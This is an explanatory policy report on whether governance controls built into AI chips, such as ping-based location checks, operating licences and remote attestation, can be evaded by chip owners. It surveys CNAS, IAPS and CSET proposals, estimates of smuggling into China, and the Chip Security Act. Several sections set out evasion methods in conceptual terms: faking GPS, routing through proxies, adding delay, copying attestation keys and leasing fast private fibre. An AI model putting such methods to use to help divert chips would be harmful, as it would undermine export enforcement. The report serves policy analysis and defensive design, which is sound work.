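# Can Governance Controls Built into AI Chips Be Evaded or Spoofed?

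## What on-chip controls do and whom they must withstand

On-chip controls are security mechanisms in an AI chip, or in the hardware attached to it, that report or limit how the chip is used. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200, are specialised data-centre processors for training or running large AI models. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022 and has widened the restrictions several times. Those rules govern the sale, but the US government has few ways to track a chip once it has left the country.

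Neither exporters nor the US Commerce Department can reliably tell who holds an exported chip or what they do with it, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Exporters check buyers against the Entity List, an official list of barred organisations, but a newly founded shell company will not be on it. A smuggler can set one up in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators can take years to expose it. In one reported case, a smuggler founded a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Moving an exported chip to a place or user that its export terms forbid is called diversion. Because officials cannot tell diverted chips from the rest, they apply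 the rules to whole countries, including their honest buyers.

On-chip controls would shift some of this checking onto the chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, sets out the proposal that later work keeps returning to. Published jointly by CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, it proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would hold the chip's keys and check that the firmware, the low-level software that operates the hardware, is genuine and up to date. Where the rules require it, the module would also check for a current operating licence. If any check failed, the module would block the chip.

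Someone will eventually find flaws in any control of this kind. The firmware check also helps fix them, because a chip that rejects outdated firmware forces its owner to install the repair.

Much of the technology is already on the market. Apple uses on-chip mechanisms to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, and Google uses them to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Nvidia's data-centre chips verify their own firmware and block a return to older versions, although CNAS judged in December 2024 that this protection would probably not stop someone with physical access. The module would also need support from outside the chip. CNAS called for a way to track who owns each chip, and for inspections where the risk justifies them.

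### Three functions and the signatures behind them

Every control described below relies on digital signatures. A signer has a secret number, called a private key, and a mathematically linked public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message, because changing a single character makes the check fail. An AI chip's attestation key is a private key unique to that chip. A printed serial number can't replace it, because anyone who has seen the number can repeat it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accordingly rates basic serial numbers as not robust against an adversary.

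A chip signs its reports to the regulator with a private key, which must stay secret even from the chip's owner. The regulator signs the licences it sends to the chip, and the chip needs only the regulator's public key to check them. That key is not secret, but the owner must not be able to replace it with another.

Location verification checks where a chip is. GPS is a weak way to do this because its signals can be faked and often fail to reach the inside of a data centre. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne, cites a demonstration in which researchers faked GPS signals for about $200. Brass and Aarne prefer ping-based location verification, in which a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and times its signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and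 the landmark. The resulting location is coarse, so the method works best for ruling places out, such as showing that a chip is not in China. It also does not identify the user, so a forbidden buyer in a permitted country would pass. IAPS therefore recommends adding a central registry that records each chip's buyer and declared location.

An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission without which the chip refuses to run or slows down. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides such a scheme into the licence, a meter that counts use (in clock cycles, for instance) and a throttle that cuts the chip's performance when the allowance runs out. Each licence names its device, so an owner cannot use one licence on many chips. It also carries a number that rises with every issue, and the chip rejects old numbers, so an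 owner cannot reuse a spent licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

A regulator who learns that a chip has been diverted does not renew its licence. The chip keeps working until the current licence runs out, and CNAS said it was not advocating a switch that would let officials turn chips off remotely whenever they chose. Shorter licences stop a diverted chip sooner, but they require more frequent renewals across perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips, and each renewal risks a fault that halts a legitimate customer's work.

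Remote attestation lets a distant party check what a chip is running. The device sends a signed statement proving its identity and software. The statement is trustworthy only if it is produced where the owner cannot interfere, so it comes from a secure enclave (also called a trusted execution environment), a protected area of the processor that shields code and data from the machine's owner. Inside the enclave, the chip takes measurements, such as which firmware it has loaded or how much computation a training run has used. The security module signs these measurements with the attestation key, and the verifier checks the signature against a public key it already has. A company could use this process to show that a training run stayed below a legal threshold without handing over the model or the data.

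These functions are at different stages of development. Ansari classifies software for ping-based location checks as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. The H100 already has an enclave, with keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture, but Ansari places attestation of AI workloads at the research stage when it must meet the standard needed for governance.

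### What tampering demands of inspectors

All of this assumes that the hardware behaves as its designers intended, but the owner has physical possession of it. Three terms describe how a chip withstands interference, and they imply very different amounts of work for inspectors.

A tamper-evident chip retains lasting traces of interference that an inspector can find quickly and cheaply, but it does not prevent the interference, so someone has to inspect it. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlines a routine in which inspectors name a random sample of chips by their unique identifiers, the data-centre operator produces them, and the inspectors examine them, often at short notice. Video cameras can cover the time between visits.

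Random sampling keeps inspection manageable as long as tampering is widespread. If an owner has altered a fraction *f* of the chips and inspectors examine *n* of them, recognising every altered one, the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A 95 per cent chance takes a sample of about 300 if one chip in 100 is altered, and about 3,000 if one in 1,000 is. Inspectors can sample only chips at known locations, not those hidden in an undeclared data centre, though an operator's failure to produce a chip itself counts as an inspection finding.

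A tamper-resistant control is difficult and expensive to interfere with. O'Gara and colleagues define the term to mean that the cost of tampering exceeds the budgets of some attackers but not all relevant ones. Inspections are therefore still necessary, but they can focus on chip owners who could afford an attack.

A tamper-proof chip would defeat every relevant attacker and make inspections almost unnecessary, but "tamper-proof" describes a goal, not a proven property. The term is also used loosely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* applies it to chips in an enclosure that destroys them when someone breaks it open, and estimates that these are one to five years away. O'Gara and colleagues would call such an enclosure tamper-respondent, which is a more careful label because an attacker who gets in without triggering the response still succeeds.

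### Three kinds of adversary

How much protection is enough depends on who owns the chip. CNAS distinguished three settings, and IAPS supplied examples for them.

| Setting | Attacker's budget | Fear of discovery | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Small | Very strong | A US technology company under domestic regulation |
| Covertly adversarial | Substantial | Wants to avoid being caught | An international shell company, or a firm with suspicious ties to an adversarial government |
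| Openly adversarial | Very large | None | A rogue state or its intelligence agency |

Whether someone tampers with a chip depends at least as much on their fear of discovery as on their money. A company that depends on its good standing with regulators has strong reason to leave a tamper-evident chip alone. But a state that doesn't care about being discovered will open the same chip, and the traces will only confirm existing suspicions.

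Smuggling starts in the middle row, because a smuggler's business depends on staying hidden, but it may not stay there. Once the chip reaches a country that shuts out the exporter's inspectors and courts, its new holder has much less to fear, even though the hardware is the same. This limits Ansari's argument that tamper-evidence is the right standard, which is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify that states keep their nuclear commitments. The analogy suits a treaty whose parties let inspectors in, but it is little help with a chip that is already somewhere inspectors cannot go.

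### From today's chips to hardened ones

CNAS did not present existing technology as ready for the harder settings, noting that firms do not typically design the commercial versions to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. This is because chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, whereas an on-chip control has to protect itself from the user. In December 2024, CNAS said that the H100's enclave could not protect against an adversary with physical access, whether a smuggler or an insider at an American data centre.

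The January report therefore proposed introducing the controls in stages. First, a firmware update could install an early form of operating licence, linked to the terms of the export licence, on chips bound for countries where diversion is likely. CNAS described this as an additional precaution for exports already planned. Tamper-evident hardware would follow, for places that inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations of chips would then move towards tamper-proofing.

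CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of concentrated work to achieve adequate hardware security. According to Ansari, the same report gives a further four years before enough of the new chips are in use. The total is five and a half to eight years, so if firms began in January 2024, enough chips would be in use between mid-2029 and early 2032. These figures are expert judgement. In April 2026, Ansari still placed on-chip metering and hardware-enforced licences at the research stage, meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Meanwhile, manufacturers keep selling chips without the controls, which adds to the stock of ungoverned hardware.

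CNAS also wanted the security tested in public before anyone relied on it. It recommended that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency set up red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find weaknesses, and pay bounties for reported flaws. As a first step, it suggested a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the security features of AI chips already on sale. The Commerce Department could then allow exports to riskier destinations based on a chip's security features.

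### Four ways a control can fail

The simplest way for an owner to evade a location check is to cut the chip's connection, so that the regulator receives no report. A missing report is ambiguous, because chips also break down, lose power or sit in data centres that operators keep offline for security. A location check therefore needs a rule for missing reports, and IAPS recommends that regulators treat a chip that stops reporting as suspicious. An operating licence handles the problem better, because a disconnected chip cannot receive a renewal and eventually stops working.

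A chip may also send a verifier false data that the verifier accepts as genuine, which is called spoofing. The chip's signature can still be valid. It proves which chip sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way, but if a meter has undercounted or a GPS receiver has picked up a fake signal, the chip will sign the false data.

An owner can bypass the check by tampering with the part of the chip that enforces the rule, so that an expired licence no longer slows the chip. This requires no false message. The regulator may have refused renewal months ago and believe the chip is idle.

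The last failure is a copied key. If an owner can read the attestation key out of a chip and load it into another device, that device can impersonate the chip from any location. The verifier's cryptographic check would work correctly but still accept the wrong device. Because each chip has its own key, one copied key hides only one chip, and an owner with 10,000 chips to hide would have to repeat the extraction 10,000 times. However, anyone who copied the licence issuer's private key could sign valid licences for every chip that accepts that issuer's licences.

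## Three views on whether the controls are worth having

People who accept that on-chip controls can fail in these ways still disagree about what to do. Some want governments to start work on stronger hardware now, so that the controls can eventually resist even attacks by states. Others would introduce weaker controls immediately, because catching some smugglers is better than losing track of chips after export. Critics expect smugglers to evade the controls, or expect the damage to foreign trust and sales to outweigh the benefits.

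### The case for hardening chips now

The argument for starting early is that hardened chips would take five and a half to eight years to come into wide use, based on January 2024 estimates by Aarne, Fist and Withers. A government that waits for a crisis before ordering such chips will probably get them after the crisis is over. Delay also leaves more old chips in use, and a manufacturer can update the firmware on those chips but cannot add a new security module.

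*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) applies similar reasoning to treaties. It argues that investing in verification now would make later agreements cheaper to check and ease the parties' security concerns, so governments would have more agreements to choose from.

Designers of stronger hardware add that there are proposed fixes for known weaknesses. Because an owner could copy a chip's key, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying the chip by its hardware fingerprint instead, a measurable pattern that small manufacturing differences leave in it. Their method recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, though only in small-scale tests. Results like this justify more research, but they don't yet show that a control would withstand an attack by an intelligence agency.

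### The case for imperfect controls

Supporters of immediate action compare the controls with current enforcement, which relies on very little information. Tim Fist, a co-author of the 2024 report, told Reuters in 2025 that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, does not know which exported chips to investigate first. Even knowing only which country each chip is in would let BIS set aside the chips that are very probably where they should be. Fist wants both rough checks now and hardened chips later.

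A location check can help even when a smuggler knows about it. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys chips and ships them to China. If the chips keep responding, their replies will take too long to reach a landmark near the declared site to have come from there. If the buyer disconnects them, the reports stop, and BIS has a reason to send an inspector. The buyer can try to defeat the check, but that takes money and skill that smuggling does not require today. The check would not help against a buyer who could defeat it easily and without being detected.

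IAPS considers purely software-based checks feasible and relatively cheap in the near future. Another IAPS report, Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describes a set of methods that governments could introduce in about a year. CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy affiliate, makes the political case in *The Chip Security Act*. It argues that without verification, officials must either block shipments to whole regions or accept smuggling from them. It says Washington could allow more exports to friendly countries if sellers could show that chips stay within about 50 miles of an approved site.

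### CSET's comparison of the methods

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked which checks are good enough to use. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published their study, *Tracking AI Chips*, in 2026, and Feldgoise explained its findings to Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The team required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It reviewed five categories:

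- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation mechanisms, which include GPS, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based location verification

Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. Every other method failed the security criterion, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. The team recommended that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the criteria.

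The researchers then compared the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would be likely to detect in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. In every scenario, ping-based verification found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. CSET concluded that the most effective system would probably combine pings with a small number of inspections, and Feldgoise told Tavenner that the inspections would be especially useful for following up suspicious cases.

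The ranking held in every scenario, so it does not depend on a single set of inputs. But it compares only relative cost, and does not show what share of diverted chips either method would find. It also comes from a model, and there is no worldwide network of landmarks to test it against. Much would change if owners could cheaply copy attestation keys, because a false reply would then be counted as a chip in its proper place.

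R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critical analysis from a Washington think tank, describes the CSET team's design, which uses 39 to 500 landmark servers and chips that sign their replies with keys held in a secure enclave. Some chips under export control have no such enclave. The team considered putting the signing function in software, firmware or hardware. Software was the cheapest and least secure option, while hardware was the most secure but would not work for chips already in use. The team recommended firmware as a compromise.

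Feldgoise conceded that ping-based verification has serious limitations, and the study acknowledges that chips may lose their connection. He said the added cost could deter some smuggling, but nobody can know how much. He does not expect enforcement to stop all smuggling. Its purpose is to find and disrupt large smuggling rings, and a check can serve that purpose even if it misses many individual chips.

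### How large the smuggling problem is

Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Together they would provide as much computing power as one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026. CAIS Action Fund puts the 2024 total at 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion.

These numbers are very uncertain. US indictments and journalists' investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and the chips in those schemes set a minimum. To estimate the total, researchers at CNAS and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, built statistical models that have to assume how much smuggling goes undetected. Feldgoise gave 50 and 90 per cent as examples of the undetected share. The true total would be twice the detected number if the share is 50 per cent and ten times if it is 90 per cent, a fivefold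 difference from the same evidence.

The evidence that chips are smuggled on a large scale is much stronger than the evidence of how many are smuggled. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the investigative non-profit C4ADS, uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

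The uncertainty matters less for deciding whether to pay for landmarks. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS estimate that a network would need 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. CAIS Action Fund's figures imply a value of about $36,000 to $50,000 per smuggled chip, so even the largest network would cost about as much each year as 250 to 350 smuggled chips. If only a tenth of the estimated number of chips were smuggled in 2024, they would still have been worth at least $500 million. The network estimate leaves out investigators' salaries, exporters' compliance costs and any lost sales, and critics of the controls think the last two are large.

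### The case against the controls

Joseph Hoefer, a government-relations strategist in Washington, argues against tracking in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025). He says owners can disable location pings or route them through other networks fairly easily, and that the system would give attackers a new target and a map of sensitive sites. He expects honest companies to bear the expense and deal with false alarms while smugglers, already skilled at hiding the final user, carry on much as before. Hoefer would spend the effort on vetting customers, supervising resellers and monitoring cloud providers.

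The industry has publicly objected that the technology is unproven. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, joined other trade groups in asking Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before it legislated. In March 2026 the association called the proposed tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). CAIS Action Fund replies that prototypes already work on H100 chips, and that nobody can validate a system at global scale, as the trade groups demand, without first deploying it.

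R Street objects on security grounds. It warns that a network path into the enclave would expose the data the enclave exists to protect, and that attackers could overwhelm the landmarks with traffic. CAIS Action Fund answers that the check would use channels Nvidia already operates for remote attestation. This partly answers the first warning, because an enclave that attests remotely already sends signed statements to the outside, but new code there could still contain new flaws. The warning about the landmarks is harder to dismiss, because an attack on them would prevent thousands of compliant chips from completing the check at the same time, and BIS could not easily pick out a smuggled chip among them.

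The commercial objection is that foreign customers may avoid American chips out of suspicion, even if the controls have no flaws. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Transformer reports that the tracking proposals appear to have added to their concerns. Nvidia responded that its chips contain no kill switches, which would let someone turn a chip off remotely, and no backdoors, which would give someone hidden access. It called both a bad idea. Ping-based verification needs neither, but a buyer who distrusts Washington may not accept that assurance, and Huawei is competing for such buyers.

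The amount of business at stake depends on the country. China is a weak example because it is trying to replace American chips anyway. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that the US decision to sell H200s there did not appear to change that effort. The risk is greater in third countries that could buy either American or Chinese chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, leaves open whether the controls would preserve global trust in American technology. Hoefer does not estimate the sales at risk, and CAIS Action Fund does not estimate the additional exports it hopes for.

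Nvidia's conduct has since weakened the commercial objection. On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang faced questions in Congress, the company announced that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its location software. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia acted under heavy political pressure, but it evidently judged that it could impose tracking on foreign customers and keep them.

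### Chips that stay put and serve a forbidden user

The strongest objection to location checks is that a chip can serve a forbidden user without moving. In Hoefer's example, a chip in Singapore might run cloud services for an American company or train models for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases. The chip could even be in the United States. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two Nvidia customers in California with Chinese owners. A perfect location check would pass every chip in such a company's American data centre.

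Better timing or stronger keys would not help here, since the reported location is true. More effective checks give Chinese developers more reason to rent computing power abroad instead of smuggling chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more generally that buyers will find a way round any single point of control. Supporters of imperfect controls can agree, because most of them propose location checks as one of several layers of enforcement.

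In November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced legal restrictions meant to stop countries under American sanctions from using advanced chips remotely through third countries, according to The News International's *Nvidia announces new chip tracking rules before Jensen Huang's Capitol Hill testimony* (2026). Nvidia says it applies the rule worldwide and supports efforts in Congress to write it into law.

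The rule addresses the right problem, but enforcing it requires knowing who the cloud customer is, and a shell company can hide a customer as well as it hides a buyer. Location checks still help in a limited way, because they give operators a reason to keep chips in countries where officials can demand customer records and order a provider to cut off a user. Officials can't do either once a chip has reached China.

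### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group that included Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsored a House version. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that goes abroad. The early text allowed 180 days. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as is practicable with the techniques then available.

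The term covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Commerce could also accept periodic audits at the buyer's site in place of pings, which gives data centres with no outside connection a way to comply. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, notes that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, so an owner might have time to rearrange the evidence before an audit.

The clause that CAIS Action Fund quotes bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means disabling a chip outside a permitted area. CAIS Action Fund overstates the clause by calling it a ban, since a manufacturer could still add these features even though the law does not require them. The same wording would also seem to rule out reading the bill as requiring operating licences, because a chip without a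 valid licence slows down or stops.

CAIS Action Fund's defense of the bill has a weakness. To reassure people worried about surveillance, the group stresses that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Elsewhere it argues that chip companies overlook smuggling because they profit from it. If that is true, the government would need some way to audit the companies' checks.

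According to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 interview in *MIT Technology Review*, Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the measures, despite the industry's claim that they were infeasible. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. His account is still plausible, because CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and the company made its own location software compulsory for some customers later that November. None of this shows that the measures would be hard to evade. Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips, which would bring the law closer to what the 2024 report proposed.

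Congress had not enacted the Chip Security Act by 3 December 2026. Negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Rehman expected the bill's final text that month. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support on 3 December for a slate of bills to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Committee members wanted those measures in the defence package.

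### The two technical questions

Some of this dispute is about trade and diplomacy, which laboratory tests cannot settle. The technical questions are whether an owner can fake a chip's location, and whether attestation keys and licence checks can withstand an owner with physical access. If owners can fake a location cheaply and without leaving a trace, the controls that Congress is considering would produce few leads about competent smugglers. If keys and licence checks cannot withstand physical access even in improved hardware, the controls cannot be expected to hold against states. The two questions are connected because a ping identifies a chip only as long as its key stays secret.

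## Can a chip's location be faked?

A chip's owner controls the building it sits in, its cables and the radio signals that reach it, so any location check that relies on what the chip receives also relies on the owner's honesty. GPS is easy to fake because civilian GPS signals carry no proof of who sent them. Brass and Aarne describe a demonstration in which University of Texas researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing a problem.

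Internet addresses are also weak evidence of location. Commercial databases match them to countries, but a server receives only the address of the last machine that forwarded the traffic. If an owner in China forwards a chip's traffic through a rented server in Malaysia, the databases will place the chip in Malaysia. Brass and Aarne cite a researcher who fooled a location method of this general type for less than $120.

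Ping-based verification relies on time instead. An owner can hold a signal back, but cannot make it travel faster than light.

### How a timed reply limits distance

For each challenge, a landmark sends the chip a new random number, which the chip signs with its attestation key. When the reply arrives, the landmark stops its timer, checks the signature and halves the round-trip time to estimate the one-way time.

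Because the challenge is new, the owner cannot prepare a reply in advance. A machine closer to the landmark cannot reply for the chip because it does not have the key. Tampering with the chip's clock does not help either, because only the landmark's clock times the reply.

Most AI chips cannot run this exchange on their own, so the server's ordinary processor handles the network traffic. In a later IAPS design, that processor can relay messages the chip has signed but cannot hold the key or sign anything. Each landmark would typically take 20 timing measurements and keep the shortest, because congestion and detours can only increase a message's travel time.

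Some proposals reverse the roles, so that the chip times replies from trusted servers and uses the timing to determine whether to run. The servers must then prove their identity as well. Otherwise, an owner could put imitation servers inside a private data centre and make the real ones appear to be nearby, as Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*.

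Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond (ms). This gives the formula that Brass and Aarne use:

**maximum distance in km = one-way time in ms × 200**

They apply it to two chips that a Japanese company has bought, using real network timings and a landmark in Osaka. One chip is in Tokyo, and its signal takes 4.665 ms to reach Osaka. It can be at most 4.665 × 200 = 933 km away, which excludes China. The company has resold the other chip to a buyer in Shanghai. That chip's signal takes 24.24 ms, so it could be up to 4,848 km away. Much of China lies within that distance, so the chip fails the check.

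The Tokyo chip passes by a small margin, because the nearest Chinese territory to Osaka, near the border city of Hunchun, is about 957 km away, 24 km beyond the limit. Shanghai is much easier to exclude because it is about 1,363 km from Osaka, and a signal would need 6.8 ms to travel that far even through a perfectly straight fibre.

Radio and laser links through air or space can carry signals faster than fibre, at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per ms. Multiplying by 300 instead of 200 gives a limit that no technology can beat, but it also makes it harder to clear chips whose owners report their location truthfully. The Tokyo chip's limit grows to about 1,400 km, which takes in Hunchun and even Shanghai, so the landmark can no longer exclude China. To pass, the chip would have to reach Osaka in less than 3.2 ms.

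After some experiments with real network timings, Brass and Aarne made a rough estimate that honest chips might fail the location check in more than half of cases under the vacuum assumption. This is because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. A signal through a straight fibre would travel the 400 km or so from Tokyo to Osaka in 2 ms, but the measured time was more than twice that. In another example, traffic between Seoul and Shanghai took slightly longer than traffic between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

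### Proving where a chip is, and where it is not

A regulator may want proof that a chip is in the data centre its owner declared, or only proof that it is not in a forbidden country. Added delay affects these two checks very differently.

An owner could declare that a chip is in Gdansk, Poland, but run it in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory about 100 km away. Slowing every reply a little would widen the area where the chip could be until it included Gdansk, so the measurements would be consistent with the false declaration. An owner can also shift the estimated position by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others, especially if the method treats a slow reply as evidence that the chip is far away. Brass and Aarne cite research in which added delay moved an estimate by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection.

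Slowing a chip's replies to disguise its location works best over short distances. An owner who declared a chip in Canada but ran it in South Africa would have to slow the replies until the chip's possible location covered both countries. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that such a large area is a warning sign.

If the regulator only wants proof that the chip is not in Russia, the owner cannot make the chip pass by delaying its replies. The chip passes only if its reply is fast enough to rule out all Russian territory. The chip in Kaliningrad is in Russia, and a slower reply only widens the area where the chip could be, which already includes Russia.

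The same reasoning answers part of Hoefer's objection that owners can route pings through other networks. A detour adds distance and therefore time, so it can make a chip in a permitted location fail the check but can't help a diverted chip pass. This is why Brass and Aarne recommend starting with the narrower task of ruling out forbidden countries, which needs simpler calculations and fewer landmarks.

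### What could still let a diverted chip pass

An unusually fast private connection could help fake a chip's location near a border. Companies lease unused optical cable, known as dark fibre, and traffic on it avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. Brass and Aarne estimate that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which a state or a large smuggling business could afford.

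Whether a private fibre line helps fake a chip's location depends on the time limit. Light in ordinary dark fibre travels at about 200 km per ms, so the line cannot beat a limit calculated at that speed. But the later IAPS design calibrates its limits to typical internet traffic, which is slower. As a result, more chips with truthfully reported locations pass, but a fast private line could exploit the extra time. Radio or laser links could beat even the fibre limit, though not one calculated at the speed of light in a vacuum.

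Nearby landmarks largely remove this conflict between security and avoiding false alarms. If a signal takes half a millisecond to reach a landmark in the same city, the chip is within 100 km if the signal travelled at fibre speed, or 150 km if it travelled at vacuum speed. Regulators could then use the strict vacuum limit and still clear most chips that are where their owners say they are, though not those very close to a forbidden country. For sites near a border, IAPS suggests adding authenticated satellite signals, such as those from Europe's Galileo system, although the owner would have to install an antenna.

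Brass and Aarne thought that several dozen landmarks would be enough worldwide, at a total cost of less than $1 million over several years. Their plan needs only a few landmarks in each region far from China and Russia, but roughly one for each major city or subregion in East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe. IAPS's later estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks is more realistic if regulators want strict limits at most large data centres.

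An adversary might also take over a landmark and make it report false times. Brass and Aarne cite a study in which controlling a third of the landmarks shifted an estimated location by about 700 km. Placing landmarks outside hostile countries reduces the risk, as does requiring measurements from more than one landmark before clearing a chip. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), by Sheng and colleagues, combines signed timing measurements with calculations that stay reliable even when a large share of the participants are dishonest.

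Nearby landmarks and strict limits offer no protection if another device has the chip's key, because the landmarks would measure the distance to that device instead of the chip. A chip registry helps by tying each key to a declared site. The owner would have to keep the substitute device near that site, and an inspector who went there to see the chip would not find it. Tee and Happel's hardware fingerprints address the same weakness.

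### Tests on real servers

Commercial proxy services forward their customers' internet traffic so that it seems to come from another country. They advertise where their servers are but offer no proof. In *How to Catch when Proxies Lie*, Weinberg, Cho and colleagues (2018) used timing to check the locations of 2,269 servers that seven services claimed were spread over 222 countries and territories. They used a few landmarks on each continent to identify which continent a server was on, then 25 more on that continent to narrow the area.

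They called a claim credible if the resulting area lay entirely inside the advertised country, and false if it lay entirely outside. They found 989 credible claims, 638 false ones and 642 uncertain ones. For 401 of the false claims, the server was not on the advertised continent. The services' claims matched five popular address databases more often than they matched the timing results, so a regulator who relied on those databases would have accepted many claims that timing showed to be false.

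More than a quarter of the cases remained uncertain, even after the researchers used lists of known data centres and network records to resolve 353 others that timing alone could not settle. A chip registry would give regulators similar help. The study is weaker evidence about determined cheats, because the services had no reason at the time to interfere with the measurements. Weinberg and colleagues warned that the services might start to interfere if such checks became common.

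*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports a more recent test on a rented server with an AI chip, the Nvidia B200. The researchers timed connections to the server from 169 devices in RIPE Atlas, a public measurement network. One device reported a reply that was impossibly fast for its registered location, and the software discarded that reading as inconsistent with the rest. Timings from the other 168 devices placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites.

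Much of this precision comes from the nearest device, which recorded a round trip of 0.79 ms. That puts the server within 79 km of the device at fibre speed, or about 119 km at vacuum speed. For a server with an older Nvidia V100, the closest useful device gave a distance limit of 298 km, and the method placed that server within 270 km of its declared site. The researchers also tried a cruder version that timed connections from a machine in Sofia to 30 distant points. Its tightest distance limit was 3,168 km, and it could not rule out that the machine was in Reykjavik.

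These results support the case for nearby landmarks, but the hosts were not trying to deceive anyone. Alpay and Alpay also timed the server's network connection without a signed reply from the chip, and relied on a hardware fingerprint to link the chip to the server. Ruling out distant cities also does not show that the method could tell Gdansk from Kaliningrad. IAPS cites studies that were accurate to about 100 km, but they took place in Europe and the United States, where networks are dense. Regulators would need similar tests in Southeast Asia, through which smugglers have moved many chips.

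### Nvidia's optional location software

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could indicate which country its chips were in, as The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reported. The software measures communication delays to Nvidia's own servers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Nvidia presented the software mainly as a way for data centres to monitor temperature, power use and faults. It described the software as opt-in and installed by customers, and said it could read data from a chip but not change how the chip worked.

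The software could not find chips whose owners wanted to hide them, because a smuggler would not install it. As long as honest customers could also decline, Nvidia could not tell from missing data whether a particular chip had been smuggled. The software could still help a company show that its chips were where they should be.

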